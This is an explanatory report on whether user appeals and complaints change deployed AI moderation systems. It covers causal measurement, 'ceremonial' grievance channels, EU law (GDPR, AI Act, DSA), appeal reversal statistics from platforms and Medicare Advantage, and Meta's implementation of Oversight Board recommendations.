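# Measuring whether user feedback and appeals change what deployed AI systems do

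## What it means for complaints to change an AI system

Companies and governments that run AI systems usually give the people affected some way to object. A user can appeal against the removal of a post, mark a chatbot's answer as bad, complain to an oversight body or comment on a draft rule. Each of these is a feedback channel, a way for people affected by a system to tell its operator that it went wrong. Operators often publish how many complaints they received and answered, which describes activity in the channel. It is harder to tell whether the system behaves differently afterwards, partly because the records that would show this are mostly held by the operator, and partly because AI systems change all the time for reasons unrelated to complaints.

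### From a complaint to a different system

Suppose a local history society posts a photograph from 1945 of soldiers pulling down a swastika flag. The platform forbids praise of hateful groups and runs a classifier, a model that scores how likely each image is to break that rule. The platform removes everything that scores above 0.90. The photograph scores 0.94, so the platform removes the post. The society files an appeal, a request to reverse that one decision.

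An appeal must first reach the platform, and many never do. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) describe a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had tried to appeal a moderation decision. Many had trouble, often because the platform gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and some platforms had no review process at all. Somebody must then read the appeal, and respondents also described requests that never got a reply.

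If a reviewer agrees with the appeal, the platform restores the photograph, which satisfies the society and closes the case. For the system to change, someone must also find the cause of the mistake, which restoring the photograph did not require. Perhaps the classifier's training data held few historical photographs, so it learned to treat any swastika as praise for Nazism. Perhaps the written rule has no exception for history, or the removal threshold is too low. Each of these problems needs a different fix, and someone with the authority to make it must decide it is worth the effort.

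The repair must also change the system's outputs. Exempting historical images in the public rules has no effect if nobody retrains the classifier or tells the reviewers. The change has to last as well, because the fault can return unintentionally if engineers train next year's model on the old labels.

Complaints do not always pass through these steps in order. A company that trains a chatbot on its users' ratings does not reverse the individual answers they rated. Staff who read rejected appeals in bulk may spot a fault that individual reviewers missed, because forty appeals about the same kind of photograph might reveal a pattern that one appeal seldom does.

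### Individual correction and system change

Restoring the society's photograph is an individual correction. The score is still 0.94 and the threshold is still 0.90, so another society that posts a similar picture tomorrow will lose it. A system change is a change to the model, rule, data or settings that alters how later cases are handled. It can be very small. For example, if the platform adds the photograph to a list of approved images, later copies of that exact file will stay up, but every other picture of a captured flag will still be at risk of removal. An appeals log may record either kind of change simply as one upheld appeal.

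Discussions of the right to contest automated decisions have tended not to separate challenges to a system from challenges to a single result. When the Australian government drafted an AI ethics framework in 2019, it proposed that people should be able to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm", which covers both. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 of the submissions that companies, universities, public bodies and individuals sent in response. The respondents disagreed about what contesting a decision is, but they agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals, and they expected it to work much as it does for decisions made by people. Some legal scholars want more. Marco Almada, whose work Lyons and colleagues review, argues for involving a representative sample of affected people while a system is being designed, so that fewer decisions need contesting later.

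An official who is overruled by a superior will probably remember it in the next similar case. A classifier with fixed settings will repeat its mistake on every similar case, including those of people who never appeal, unless someone uses the reversed decision to correct it.

A channel that only corrects individual cases can still be valuable. Lyons and colleagues, like much of the legal literature, hold that being able to contest a decision that seriously affects one's life upholds dignity and autonomy. Someone who gets a hearing, a reason and a restored account has benefited even if the software hasn't changed. This is a good argument for having appeals, but it doesn't support a company's claim that user feedback improves the system, which can be false even if every appellant gets a fair hearing.

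### The causal effect of complaints

Testing such a claim requires a definition of what it would mean for complaints to make a difference. Let B stand for some measured behaviour of the system, for instance the percentage of historical photographs that it wrongly removes. The causal effect of the complaints is then:

**effect = B(with complaints) − B(without complaints)**

Both terms refer to the same system over the same period. A negative result means that complaints reduced wrongful removals. Only one of the terms can ever be observed, because the platform either received the complaints or did not. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986.

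The effect of complaints is the difference between what the system does and what it would have done without them. Comparing the system before and after the complaints can overstate or understate that effect, as some invented figures show. Suppose a platform wrongly removed 12% of historical photographs in January, received many complaints in February, and wrongly removed 5% in June. The rate fell by seven percentage points. But if the company had long planned to release a better classifier in April, and that release alone would have brought the rate down to 6%, the complaints account for only one point. If instead the rate had stayed at 12% when a surge of new material would otherwise have pushed it to 20%, the complaints would have lowered it by eight points, but the before-and-after comparison would show no change.

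A system may change after a complaint for reasons other than the complaint. These other possible causes are called confounders, and they are common. People complain most when a system is at its worst, and some bad spells end on their own. A scandal that leads to many appeals also draws in journalists, advertisers and legislators, any of whom may be the real reason the company acted.

Random assignment gets round the missing term by working with averages. Imagine that researchers list 200 distinct faults in a system, toss a coin for each, and file complaints only about those that come up heads. The company would have fixed some of the faults anyway. Since the coin has no connection with a fault's prospects, though, about as many of those should land in one half as in the other. A model release in April affects both halves alike and drops out when the researchers subtract:

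**estimated average effect = average B (complaint filed) − average B (no complaint filed)**

Besides the effect, only chance variation remains. It shrinks as the number of faults grows, and standard statistical methods can put limits on it.

The method has an important weakness for AI systems, because many of them run one model for everybody. Suppose researchers randomise users instead of faults, and complaints from one group lead the company to retrain the shared model. Both groups then get the improved model, so the difference between them is zero even though the complaints had a large effect. Researchers therefore have to randomise something the system can treat separately, such as topics, places or personalised accounts. Even then, fixing one fault may also fix related ones.

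The effect of receiving more complaints also differs from the effect of having a channel for them. An experiment usually measures the first, because it adds complaints to a system that already receives many. The ten-thousandth report of a fault may change nothing, even if the first hundred revealed it.

### Ceremonial channels

A complaint channel is ceremonial if it receives and answers complaints but the system behaves as it would have without them. Its effect under the formula is zero, even if the replies are prompt and courteous.

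A test that only measured whether complaints change the system would give a low score to channels that correctly reject some of them. People appeal against correct removals as well as mistaken ones, and organised groups file complaints in bulk to get a rule changed in their favour. An operator that granted every complaint would show a large causal effect but have a worse system. The test therefore has to be whether the system changes in response to valid complaints and not invalid ones.

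This test depends on who decides which complaints are valid. If the operator alone decides, it can pass by rejecting nearly all of them. A better standard is the judgment of independent reviewers who apply the platform's published rules without knowing what the platform decided. They can settle whether the flag photograph broke the rule, but not whether the rule itself is unjust, since that is a dispute about values. A measurement that counts only breaches of the operator's rules will therefore leave out complaints about the rules themselves.

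Some valid complaints also concern mistakes that no sensible repair would remove. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would save the society's photograph but would also let through some actual propaganda, so an operator could reasonably leave it unchanged. One unrepaired fault is therefore weak evidence that a channel is ceremonial. The evidence is much stronger when many valid complaints, including some that would be easy to act on, change nothing.

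The word "ceremonial" comes from organisational sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that modern organisations have many offices, programmes and procedures that bear little relation to their daily work because these structures give them legitimacy. Once a society regards a certain structure as the mark of a proper organisation, adopting it brings support and resources whether or not it improves the work. Such structures often hinder practical work and contradict one another. Organisations cope by letting their actual work diverge from the formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

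Decoupling lasts only while nobody inspects the organisation closely, which is the part of the theory most relevant to measurement. Meyer and Rowan proposed that such organisations minimise inspection and let data on results disappear from view. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they wrote, and schools play down measures of achievement. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies cooperate by taking the formal structure at face value, because relying on it is more stable than inspecting. A company with an appeals channel would be doing the equivalent if it published its number of appeals and its response times but not how often a fault recurs after the company has admitted it. The absence of that figure proves little by itself, since it is expensive to produce.

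The theory does not assume bad faith. Meyer and Rowan thought the confidence that people show in such structures was "in no way fraudulent", and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse. They argued from examples and did not test their propositions on data, so their article gives a reason to check whether a channel changes the system but does not show whether any particular one does. The causal test does not depend on motive either. Engineers may learn from an appeals form that their company set up purely for appearances, and a sincere team may answer every letter without ever getting a change into the model.

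Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied a similar idea to legal compliance. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) she argued that American civil rights law forbade employers to discriminate but did not define compliance. Employers responded with visible signs of attention to the law, such as equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which could exist whether or not hiring and promotion changed. The following year Edelman, Howard Erlanger and John Lande published interviews with the people who handled discrimination complaints inside companies. These handlers tended to recast discrimination claims as ordinary management problems, such as poor communication or personality clashes. They could then smooth over the dispute without anyone asking whether the employer had discriminated. In later work with Christopher Uggen and Erlanger, Edelman argued that courts had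 come to accept grievance procedures as evidence of compliance. If the same happens with AI, companies that are legally required to provide a complaint channel may do so and change little else.

### What the law requires

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, say that complaints should lead to system changes as well as individual corrections. Under Principle 31, grievance mechanisms outside the courts should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights and "a source of continuous learning". The commentary recommends regular analysis of the frequency, patterns and causes of grievances, so that the institution can alter the practices that produced them. However, the Principles do not bind companies.

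European law binds them but requires less. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. The removal of one photograph may well fall short of that threshold. Where a covered decision rests on consent or a contract, the person affected can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Lyons and colleagues note that official guidance points to an internal review by the organisation that made the decision, but does not specify how to carry it out. Article 22 does not require operators to change the system after a successful challenge, although the legislators urged them in the regulation's non-binding preamble to correct the factors that lead to inaccuracies.

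Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package of amendments to EU digital law. An early compromise draft among the member states dropped that rewrite, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White reported on 22 October 2026 that the member states had agreed on a position to take into negotiations. The existing wording stands until those negotiations produce a law.

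The EU AI Act adds two rights. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority* reproduces the article's wording, which requires the authority to take the complaint into account in its work. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the article took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026, a date the July 2026 amendments left unchanged.

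Complaints about AI systems inside the largest platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, go to the European Commission's AI Office, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains. This route would do little for the history society, because a mistaken removal is not in itself a breach of the AI Act. Appeals against removals fall under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. On its *AI Act complaints tool* page, the Commission promises complainants a reference number and a notice if the matter is outside the Office's remit. Under the amended AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, a complaint can prompt the Office to demand information or inspect premises, but the operator has a duty to change its system only if there is a breach. If the Office finds one, it can order the operator to put things right, and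 the operator must describe the measures it has taken.

Article 86 gives people who believe a decision has significantly harmed them a right to have the organisation that made it explain what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The text in the European Commission's *Article 86* includes no right to have the decision reversed or the system changed. The right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, but only to the Act's listed high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to that list until 2 December 2027. It is unclear how much anyone can do with the right before then.

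None of these three articles obliges an operator to change a system because somebody complained about it. The closest thing to such a duty is in a narrow ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such material breaks the law unless it has adequate safeguards to prevent this and "to correct observed or reported misuse". A user's report therefore has some legal weight against the system itself. The wording is still ambiguous, because a provider might claim to have corrected the misuse by deleting the reported image and blocking the account, even though the generator could still make the same picture for someone else.

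## How often platforms reverse their decisions on appeal

The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that the platform or an outside body overturns. Platforms and regulators give this figure more readily than any other about appeals. Many published reversal rates come from the EU, where the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to let users appeal and the largest platforms to report the outcomes.

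### Two routes under the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the DSA requires a platform to run a free internal complaints system and to keep it open for at least six months after a decision. The history society could use it to contest the removal of its photograph, and someone who had reported a post could use it to contest the platform's decision to leave the post up. The platform may not rely on software alone to decide a complaint, and it must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. The article does not require the platform to look for the cause of the mistake.

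Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven such bodies, all free for users. The platform pays even when it wins, which the authors think rewards the number of cases over the quality of the rulings. Platforms must deal with these bodies in good faith but do not have to follow their rulings.

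The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (February 2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

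Both rates were higher in the second half of 2025. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the reports that the largest platforms filed for those six months. The platforms decided 45.3 million internal complaints and wholly or partly reversed their original decisions in 39.1% of them. The rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN, with TikTok at 46.2%. YouTube's low rate could mean that it makes few mistakes or that it rarely admits them. Outside bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the same period, 85.5% of them against the platform.

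### Rulings made without seeing the content

Rulings made without anyone looking at the disputed post probably explain much of the jump from 52% to 85.5%. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. When the Centre accepts a case, it asks the platform for the content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre can rule for the user by default. Such a ruling penalises the platform for not cooperating, but doesn't assess whether it applied its rules correctly.

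Appeals Centre Europe separates the two kinds of ruling in both of its *Transparency Reports* (2025, 2026). The periods they cover overlap by five months, so the counts cannot be added together.

| | November 2024 to August 2025 | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,565 | 10,285 |
| Upheld the platform after review | 23% | 12% |
| Overturned the platform after review | 25% | 17% |
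| Overturned the platform by default | 52% | 72% |
| Overturned, as a share of all decisions | 77% | 88% |
| Overturned, as a share of reviewed decisions | just over 50% | 59% |

The 88% figure is a misleading measure of wrong decisions, because the Centre disagreed with the platform in only 59% of the cases it could examine. The Centre began issuing default rulings in August 2025, and its monthly output rose from 110 decisions to 818. The Commission's 52% figure covers the first half of that year, before the change.

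Most default rulings concern suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but had reviewed fewer than 150 of them by the end of March 2026. It sided with the user in 35% of the suspension disputes it reviewed, compared with 52% of those over removed posts and 63% of those over posts that platforms had left up despite a report.

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, shows the same problem at User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. In cases about restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to supply the post, it based 66% of its 2025 rulings on missing information, nearly all of them in the user's favour.

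### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

A user who wins before an outside body still depends on the platform to act. In its first report, Appeals Centre Europe found that Meta had carried out around 100 rulings against Facebook and Instagram, about half of those it had responded to. TikTok had carried out half of the 20 rulings it had responded to. These rates leave out every ruling that got no response. The Centre's percentages imply roughly 1,000 rulings against Facebook and Instagram in that period, so Meta is known to have carried out only about a tenth of them. That figure may be slightly unfair to Meta, because the Centre issued about half of all its decisions in the final month, which left little time to respond.

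In its second report, Appeals Centre Europe still had no consistent data on what platforms did after its rulings, but it described what happened in one large group of disputes. Three civil society organisations, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, had brought these disputes over hateful posts that platforms left up. The Centre reviewed the content in more than 1,000 of the cases and found against the platform in 68%, so about 700 rulings called for a removal. It knew of only "a handful" that platforms had carried out. In the other cases, the platforms had rejected the ruling or had not replied.

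User Rights can report more because it routinely asks platforms what they did with its rulings. According to Eder and colleagues, platforms handled the content as it recommended in 64.9% of cases, with TikTok near 90% and Meta around 13%. Those figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing needed to change. If only complainants who got what they asked for are counted, the figures are 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta. Some of the authors work for User Rights and the rest for a company that sells moderation software, so both employers would benefit if platforms took part more fully. Even so, the gap between TikTok and Meta is too large to be explained by a choice of wording.

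The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* also lists implementation as one of five problem areas. Outside researchers prepared the study, and the Commission published it in November 2026.

Even a platform that carried out every ruling would only be correcting individual decisions. Appeals Centre Europe decides each dispute separately and keeps general observations about policy out of its decisions, though it has passed some patterns to regulators. The Slovak organisation digiQ, for instance, won 84% of its reviewed cases, and most of the posts were hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' automated filters had missed or that had never been assessed. These results suggest a fault in how the filters handle Slovak. Eder and colleagues argue that platforms could use such trends to adjust thresholds or retrain moderators, but give no example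 of a platform that did.

### The Commission's case against Meta

Winning an appeal is harder for people who cannot explain why the platform was wrong. In October 2025, the European Commission took the provisional view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta*). The appeal forms did not appear to allow explanations or supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. A history society using such a form to appeal the removal of its photograph could not explain that the soldiers were tearing the flag down.

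Meta responded by offering changes. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made them legally binding and gave the company four months to introduce them (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Such commitments replace a final ruling on whether the company broke the law. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will reach the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. The commitments also cover access to the internal appeals system, and the Commission will monitor whether Meta keeps them.

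Three days later, the European Commission alleged in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had not done enough to stop scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It said the company "failed to learn from previous experiences" although the risk stayed much the same through four annual assessments. It also found the tools for reporting such advertisements inadequate. Meta can still contest these preliminary findings.

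By March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe had found rule-breaking in 80% of 45 disputes about suspected scams that platforms had left up. By November, it had found rule-breaking in 86% of more than 1,000 such disputes, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). The platforms' filters may have improved in between without lowering that percentage, because people only dispute the scams that the filters miss.

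### Denied treatment in Medicare Advantage

American health insurance has a longer series of appeal figures. Medicare Advantage is the privately run form of Medicare, the public insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Its insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they pay for it.

Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials. Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

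The newest data, from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), cover 2025. The six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests and overturned 67% of appealed denials. Unlike the earlier figure of 80.7%, the 67% excludes smaller insurers and urgent requests and weights each company by its enrolment, so the drop does not show that insurers became stricter or more accurate.

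Appeal procedures also affect reversal rates. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Government inspectors have suggested that the prospect of this review makes insurers consider the first appeal more carefully. KFF found lower reversal rates in two markets without automatic outside review: 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces.

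KFF notes that insurers use AI to review requests, and it thinks this kind of technology partly explains why the median answer now takes about a day. But the government doesn't require insurers to report whether a person or a program made each decision, so the number of automated denials is unknown. The Medicare series is therefore good evidence about who appeals and how often they win, but not about AI.

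### Who appeals

People who appeal are not a random sample of those affected. In 2024, people appealed 11.5% of the insurers' treatment denials, and the insurers overturned 80.7% of those, or about 9% of all denials. If people had appealed every denial, the share overturned could have been anywhere from 9% (if the insurers had rejected every additional appeal) to 98% (if they had granted every one). Even an overturned denial need not have been a mistake on the evidence the insurer first had, since the original request may have lacked a document, as KFF points out.

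A reversal rate can also stay steady while the system changes, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Medicare Advantage insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials in every year from 2019 to 2024. This could happen if insurers learned nothing from their mistakes, or if they made fewer mistakes each year but doctors appealed only when they were confident of winning.

A few organisations can shape the totals in the European disputes. About half of the disputes over posts left up in which Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the content came from the three civil society groups that brought it hate speech cases. Its 63% rate for such posts therefore depends heavily on what those groups were looking for. Platforms also affect the mix of appeals by suspending people who file hopeless ones. Maynard found that YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions in six months for "manifestly unfounded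 complaints". Such suspensions should push the reversal rate up, though YouTube's remained among the lowest.

### Two platforms with the same reversal rate

One can learn little about a system from its reversal rate, as an invented example shows. Platform A and Platform B each remove 80,000 posts a month, 10,000 of which broke no rule. On both platforms, users appeal 30% of the wrongful removals and 10% of the correct ones, which makes 3,000 justified appeals and 7,000 unjustified ones. If the reviewers judge every case correctly, both platforms reverse 30% of the appealed decisions.

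Platform A uses each month's reversed decisions to correct its classifier, while Platform B restores the posts but leaves its classifier unchanged. Six months later, Platform A wrongly removes only 2,500 posts a month. It has also begun telling users exactly which rule they broke, and now only 2.5% of those who did break one appeal.

| | Both platforms, month 1 | Platform A, month 7 | Platform B, month 7 |
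|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 10,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Justified appeals | 3,000 | 750 | 3,000 |
| Unjustified appeals | 7,000 | 1,750 | 7,000 |
| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Platform A has cut its wrongful removals by three quarters, but its reversal rate is the same as Platform B's. Without the clearer notices, its rate would have dropped to 750 out of 7,750 appeals, or just under 10%. Outsiders could not have interpreted that drop either, because a platform that kept its faulty classifier and started turning down two thirds of justified appeals would report nearly the same rate, 10%.

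The arithmetic can be put in general form. Let E be the number of wrongful removals and C the number of correct ones, and let p and q be the shares of each that users appeal. With accurate reviewers,

**reversal rate = pE / (pE + qC)**

Correcting the classifier lowers E, but the reversal rate also depends on p, q and C, which are affected by things like the design of the appeal form and what users post. Meta's new procedures could change its reversal rate in 2027 even if its classifiers stay the same.

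The number of appeals is no better a guide. Platform A's appeals fell from 10,000 to 2,500, but hiding the appeal form could have caused the same drop. Real platforms have behaved like Platform B. Meta's systems, for example, kept removing a cartoon about the Colombian police even though nearly every appeal against its removal succeeded. Telling the two platforms apart requires checking whether faults return after the platform has admitted them, which the recurrence rate, defined later, is meant to measure.

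### Missing denominators and conflicting records

Published data often omit how many decisions a platform made, how many of those were automated, and how many were appealed, which limits what outsiders can learn from reversals. Maynard found that Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints for the second half of 2025 but no outcomes. KFF notes that American insurers only have to publish percentages for 2025, so an insurer that reports approving 0% of appeals may have rejected a thousand or received none.

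A platform's rejection rate can also depend on which appeals are counted. Automattic's *Report Appeals*, which covers the blogging site Tumblr, lists 161 appeals from people who disagreed with how the company had handled their reports. The company approved none, rejected two and classed the other 159 as invalid. Its rejection rate is therefore about 1% of all appeals, or 100% of the valid ones.

Outsiders can get around this problem by choosing the cases themselves. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found that in 2024 platforms removed 44% of 301 pieces of content it considered illegal. The denominator is known, but the test depends on HateAid's legal judgment and mostly covers first reports, not appeals.

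EU law requires platforms to record each moderation decision in a public database and to publish summary reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two sources for eight social media platforms in the second half of 2025, the first period in which the reports had to follow a common template. The comparison covered actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, for which the two counts should agree. The counts were close for Facebook and Instagram. YouTube, excluding advertisements, reported 30 million actions but had about 170,000 in the database. TikTok reported 259 million and had 169 million in the database.

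Such gaps also affect any comparison of the number of appeals with the number of actions a platform takes. TikTok decided 15.4 million internal complaints in those six months, equal to 6% of its actions by one count and 9% by the other. Both percentages are rough, because some complaints concern posts that TikTok left up.

TikTok also reported that its automated moderation had a precision of 97.6%, meaning that almost everything it flagged broke the rules. This is compatible with a 46% reversal rate because the 7.1 million decisions that TikTok reversed were less than 3% of the actions it reported. The true error rate would also include mistakes that nobody appealed, and neither figure indicates how many there were.

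The records are least reliable on automation. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million database entries from late 2023 and early 2024 and concluded that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. Yet Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports while marking no decision in the database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its entries as manual, even though it acted on the posts almost as soon as they appeared. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a separate reversal rate for automated decisions or track it across classifier versions.

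## What Meta did with the Oversight Board's recommendations

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, created the Oversight Board in 2020. The Board can get internal data from Meta that is unavailable to researchers who work from public databases, and since 2021 it has tracked what Meta does with its recommendations. The Board's records are probably the fullest account of an outside body trying to turn users' appeals into system changes.

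### Rulings and recommendations

Users who disagree with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up can appeal to the Board. If the Board takes the case, Meta must follow its ruling on that post. The Board can also recommend changes to the company's rules and systems. Meta must respond publicly to each recommendation within 60 days, but it does not have to follow any of them. If the Board ruled for the history society, Meta would have to restore the photograph but could decline a recommendation to improve its classifier.

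The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* counts 558,235 appeals that year, a third more than in 2023, and 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Users whose cases the Board doesn't pick can benefit only if the cases it does pick lead to changes that also cover theirs. The Board made 48 recommendations in 2024, and its claim to influence rests mainly on what Meta does with them.

### How the Board checks Meta's work

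At first the Board noted only whether Meta had agreed to a recommendation. *Burden of Proof*, by Board staff members Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, reports that the Board could not tell whether Meta had followed through or had even understood the request. In one early case the Board asked for a report on how Meta had enforced its rules in general during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Meta replied with a promise about COVID-19 misinformation. In July 2021 the Board set up a committee to follow up on its recommendations, and it also hired a data team. It now tries to ask for one change at a time and to state in advance what would count as proof.

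The staff first grade Meta's reply on whether it addresses every part of the recommendation, gives a timetable and commits the company to concrete action. A reply that does all three is "comprehensive", one that does two is "somewhat comprehensive", and anything less is "not comprehensive". By December 2023, 53% of Meta's first replies had received the middle grade because they lacked a timetable. These grades measure only what Meta promises, so a reply could be graded "comprehensive" even if Meta never kept the commitment.

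The staff then grade what Meta did. The table gives the Board's count for 18 August 2025, with shortened category names.

| Status | What it means | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Verified in full | Meta published information that lets the Board confirm the change | 60 |
| Verified in part | Meta proved that it made a central part of the change, but left something out or did it differently | 47 |
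| In progress | Meta has committed to the change but has not yet shown that it made it | 89 |
| Unproved | Meta says it made the change, or already did what the Board asked, but published no proof | 47 |
| Declined after study | Meta looked into the change, decided against it and explained why | 12 |
| Declined | Meta said it would take no further action | 34 |
| Omitted or reframed | Meta did not respond, or turned the request into something else | 26 |

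The rows add up to 315, but the Board counted 317 recommendations. The other two may have been waiting for Meta's first reply, a separate category on the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* page.

To verify a change, the staff need evidence that Meta did what it said it would do, which they call implementation data. An internal process document or a screenshot of a new user notice might be enough. Impact data concern the results, such as error rates or how often users break the rules again. If Meta told its reviewers to allow historical images, the new instruction would be implementation data, and the share of those images that it wrongly removed before and after the change would be impact data. A recommendation can count as fully implemented without any impact data.

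The Board has to negotiate for both kinds of data. Meta sometimes withholds data on privacy or security grounds, and sometimes it does not track what the Board wants to know. For example, the Board has asked for the test sets of Meta's classifiers, with the correct label for each post, the classifier's output and the threshold for action. With these, it could calculate the effect of raising or lowering the threshold.

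Changes to written rules are the easiest to verify because anyone can read the new text. In December 2023, they made up 51% of the recommendations that the Board had confirmed as fully or partly carried out. Changes to enforcement, which includes classifiers, human review and appeals, made up 29%. Among the recommendations still in progress, 28% were about written rules and 47% were about enforcement.

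### Implementation rates from 19% to 80%

The share of recommendations that Meta has implemented depends on which rows of the Board's table count as success.

| What counts as success | Recommendations | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified in full | 60 | 19% |
| Verified in full or in part | 107 | 34% |
| The above, plus unproved | 154 | 49% |
| The above, plus in progress | 243 | 77% |

The Board's own headline figure is 74%, which its annual report defines as the share of recommendations that are "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". The 77% covers the same groups, and the report does not explain the difference.

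The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a December 2025 review of its first five years, states without the Board's earlier qualifications that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. The Board's count four months earlier supported at most 49%, even including recommendations that Meta said it had implemented but had not proved. To reach 75%, Meta would have had to finish about 84 of the 89 recommendations in progress at the time of that count. In 2026, MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* repeated the 75% figure as fact.

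Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives an even higher figure. By the end of 2025, Meta had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered. The 80% includes proposals Meta may still reject.

A fairer measure might leave out unfinished work, since some changes take years. In January 2021, the Board recommended that Meta align the rules of Facebook and Instagram, and Meta did so only in 2024 or early 2025. Among recommendations that Meta had finished with or declined, the share verified as at least partly implemented rose from 41% in December 2023 to 47% in August 2025. All of that growth came from partial implementation, while the share verified as fully implemented stayed at about 26%.

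Newer figures come only from Meta, whose *Oversight Board recommendations* page lists 21 replies between January and early June 2026. Meta promised to carry out four of the recommendations in full and nine in part, was still studying three, said it already followed four, and refused one. It had not marked any of the 21 as complete.

Meta's use of "complete" is also looser than the Board's. The Board had recommended that Meta give researchers who used CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, quick access to its replacement, the Meta Content Library. As proof, it wanted a list of those researchers and how long each had waited. In its update for the second half of 2025, Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy. It described improvements to the application process and marked the recommendation complete. Meta did much the same with a second recommendation. The Board had asked for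 a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers could continue their work with the new tool, and Meta pointed to user feedback and a log of product updates instead.

None of these rates measures whether a change lasted. After a 2021 case about protests in Russia, Meta began warning some users that a post they were about to publish might break the rules. It sent more than 100 million of these warnings in 12 weeks of 2023, and users deleted their posts more than 20% of the time. The Board later asked for a comparable feature in case "this intervention is no longer in effect", a recommendation Meta answered in February 2026. The warnings are one of the Board's best-documented successes, but this wording suggests the Board did not know whether Meta still used them.

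### Breast cancer posts and the Wampum Belt

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture to raise awareness of the signs of breast cancer, and an automated system removed it under the nudity rules. The Board overturned the decision and recommended that Meta improve its detection of images with text on them, to stop its systems flagging such posts by mistake. Meta agreed, and in July 2021 it improved its existing classifier and launched a new one to recognise health content.

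Meta later reported that over 30 days in 2023, the improved classifier sent 2,500 posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically, and the new one did the same for another 1,000. (The Board's five-year review gives 28 days for the second figure.) These numbers are more useful than most impact data because they imply a comparison with what would have happened to the same posts without the software changes.

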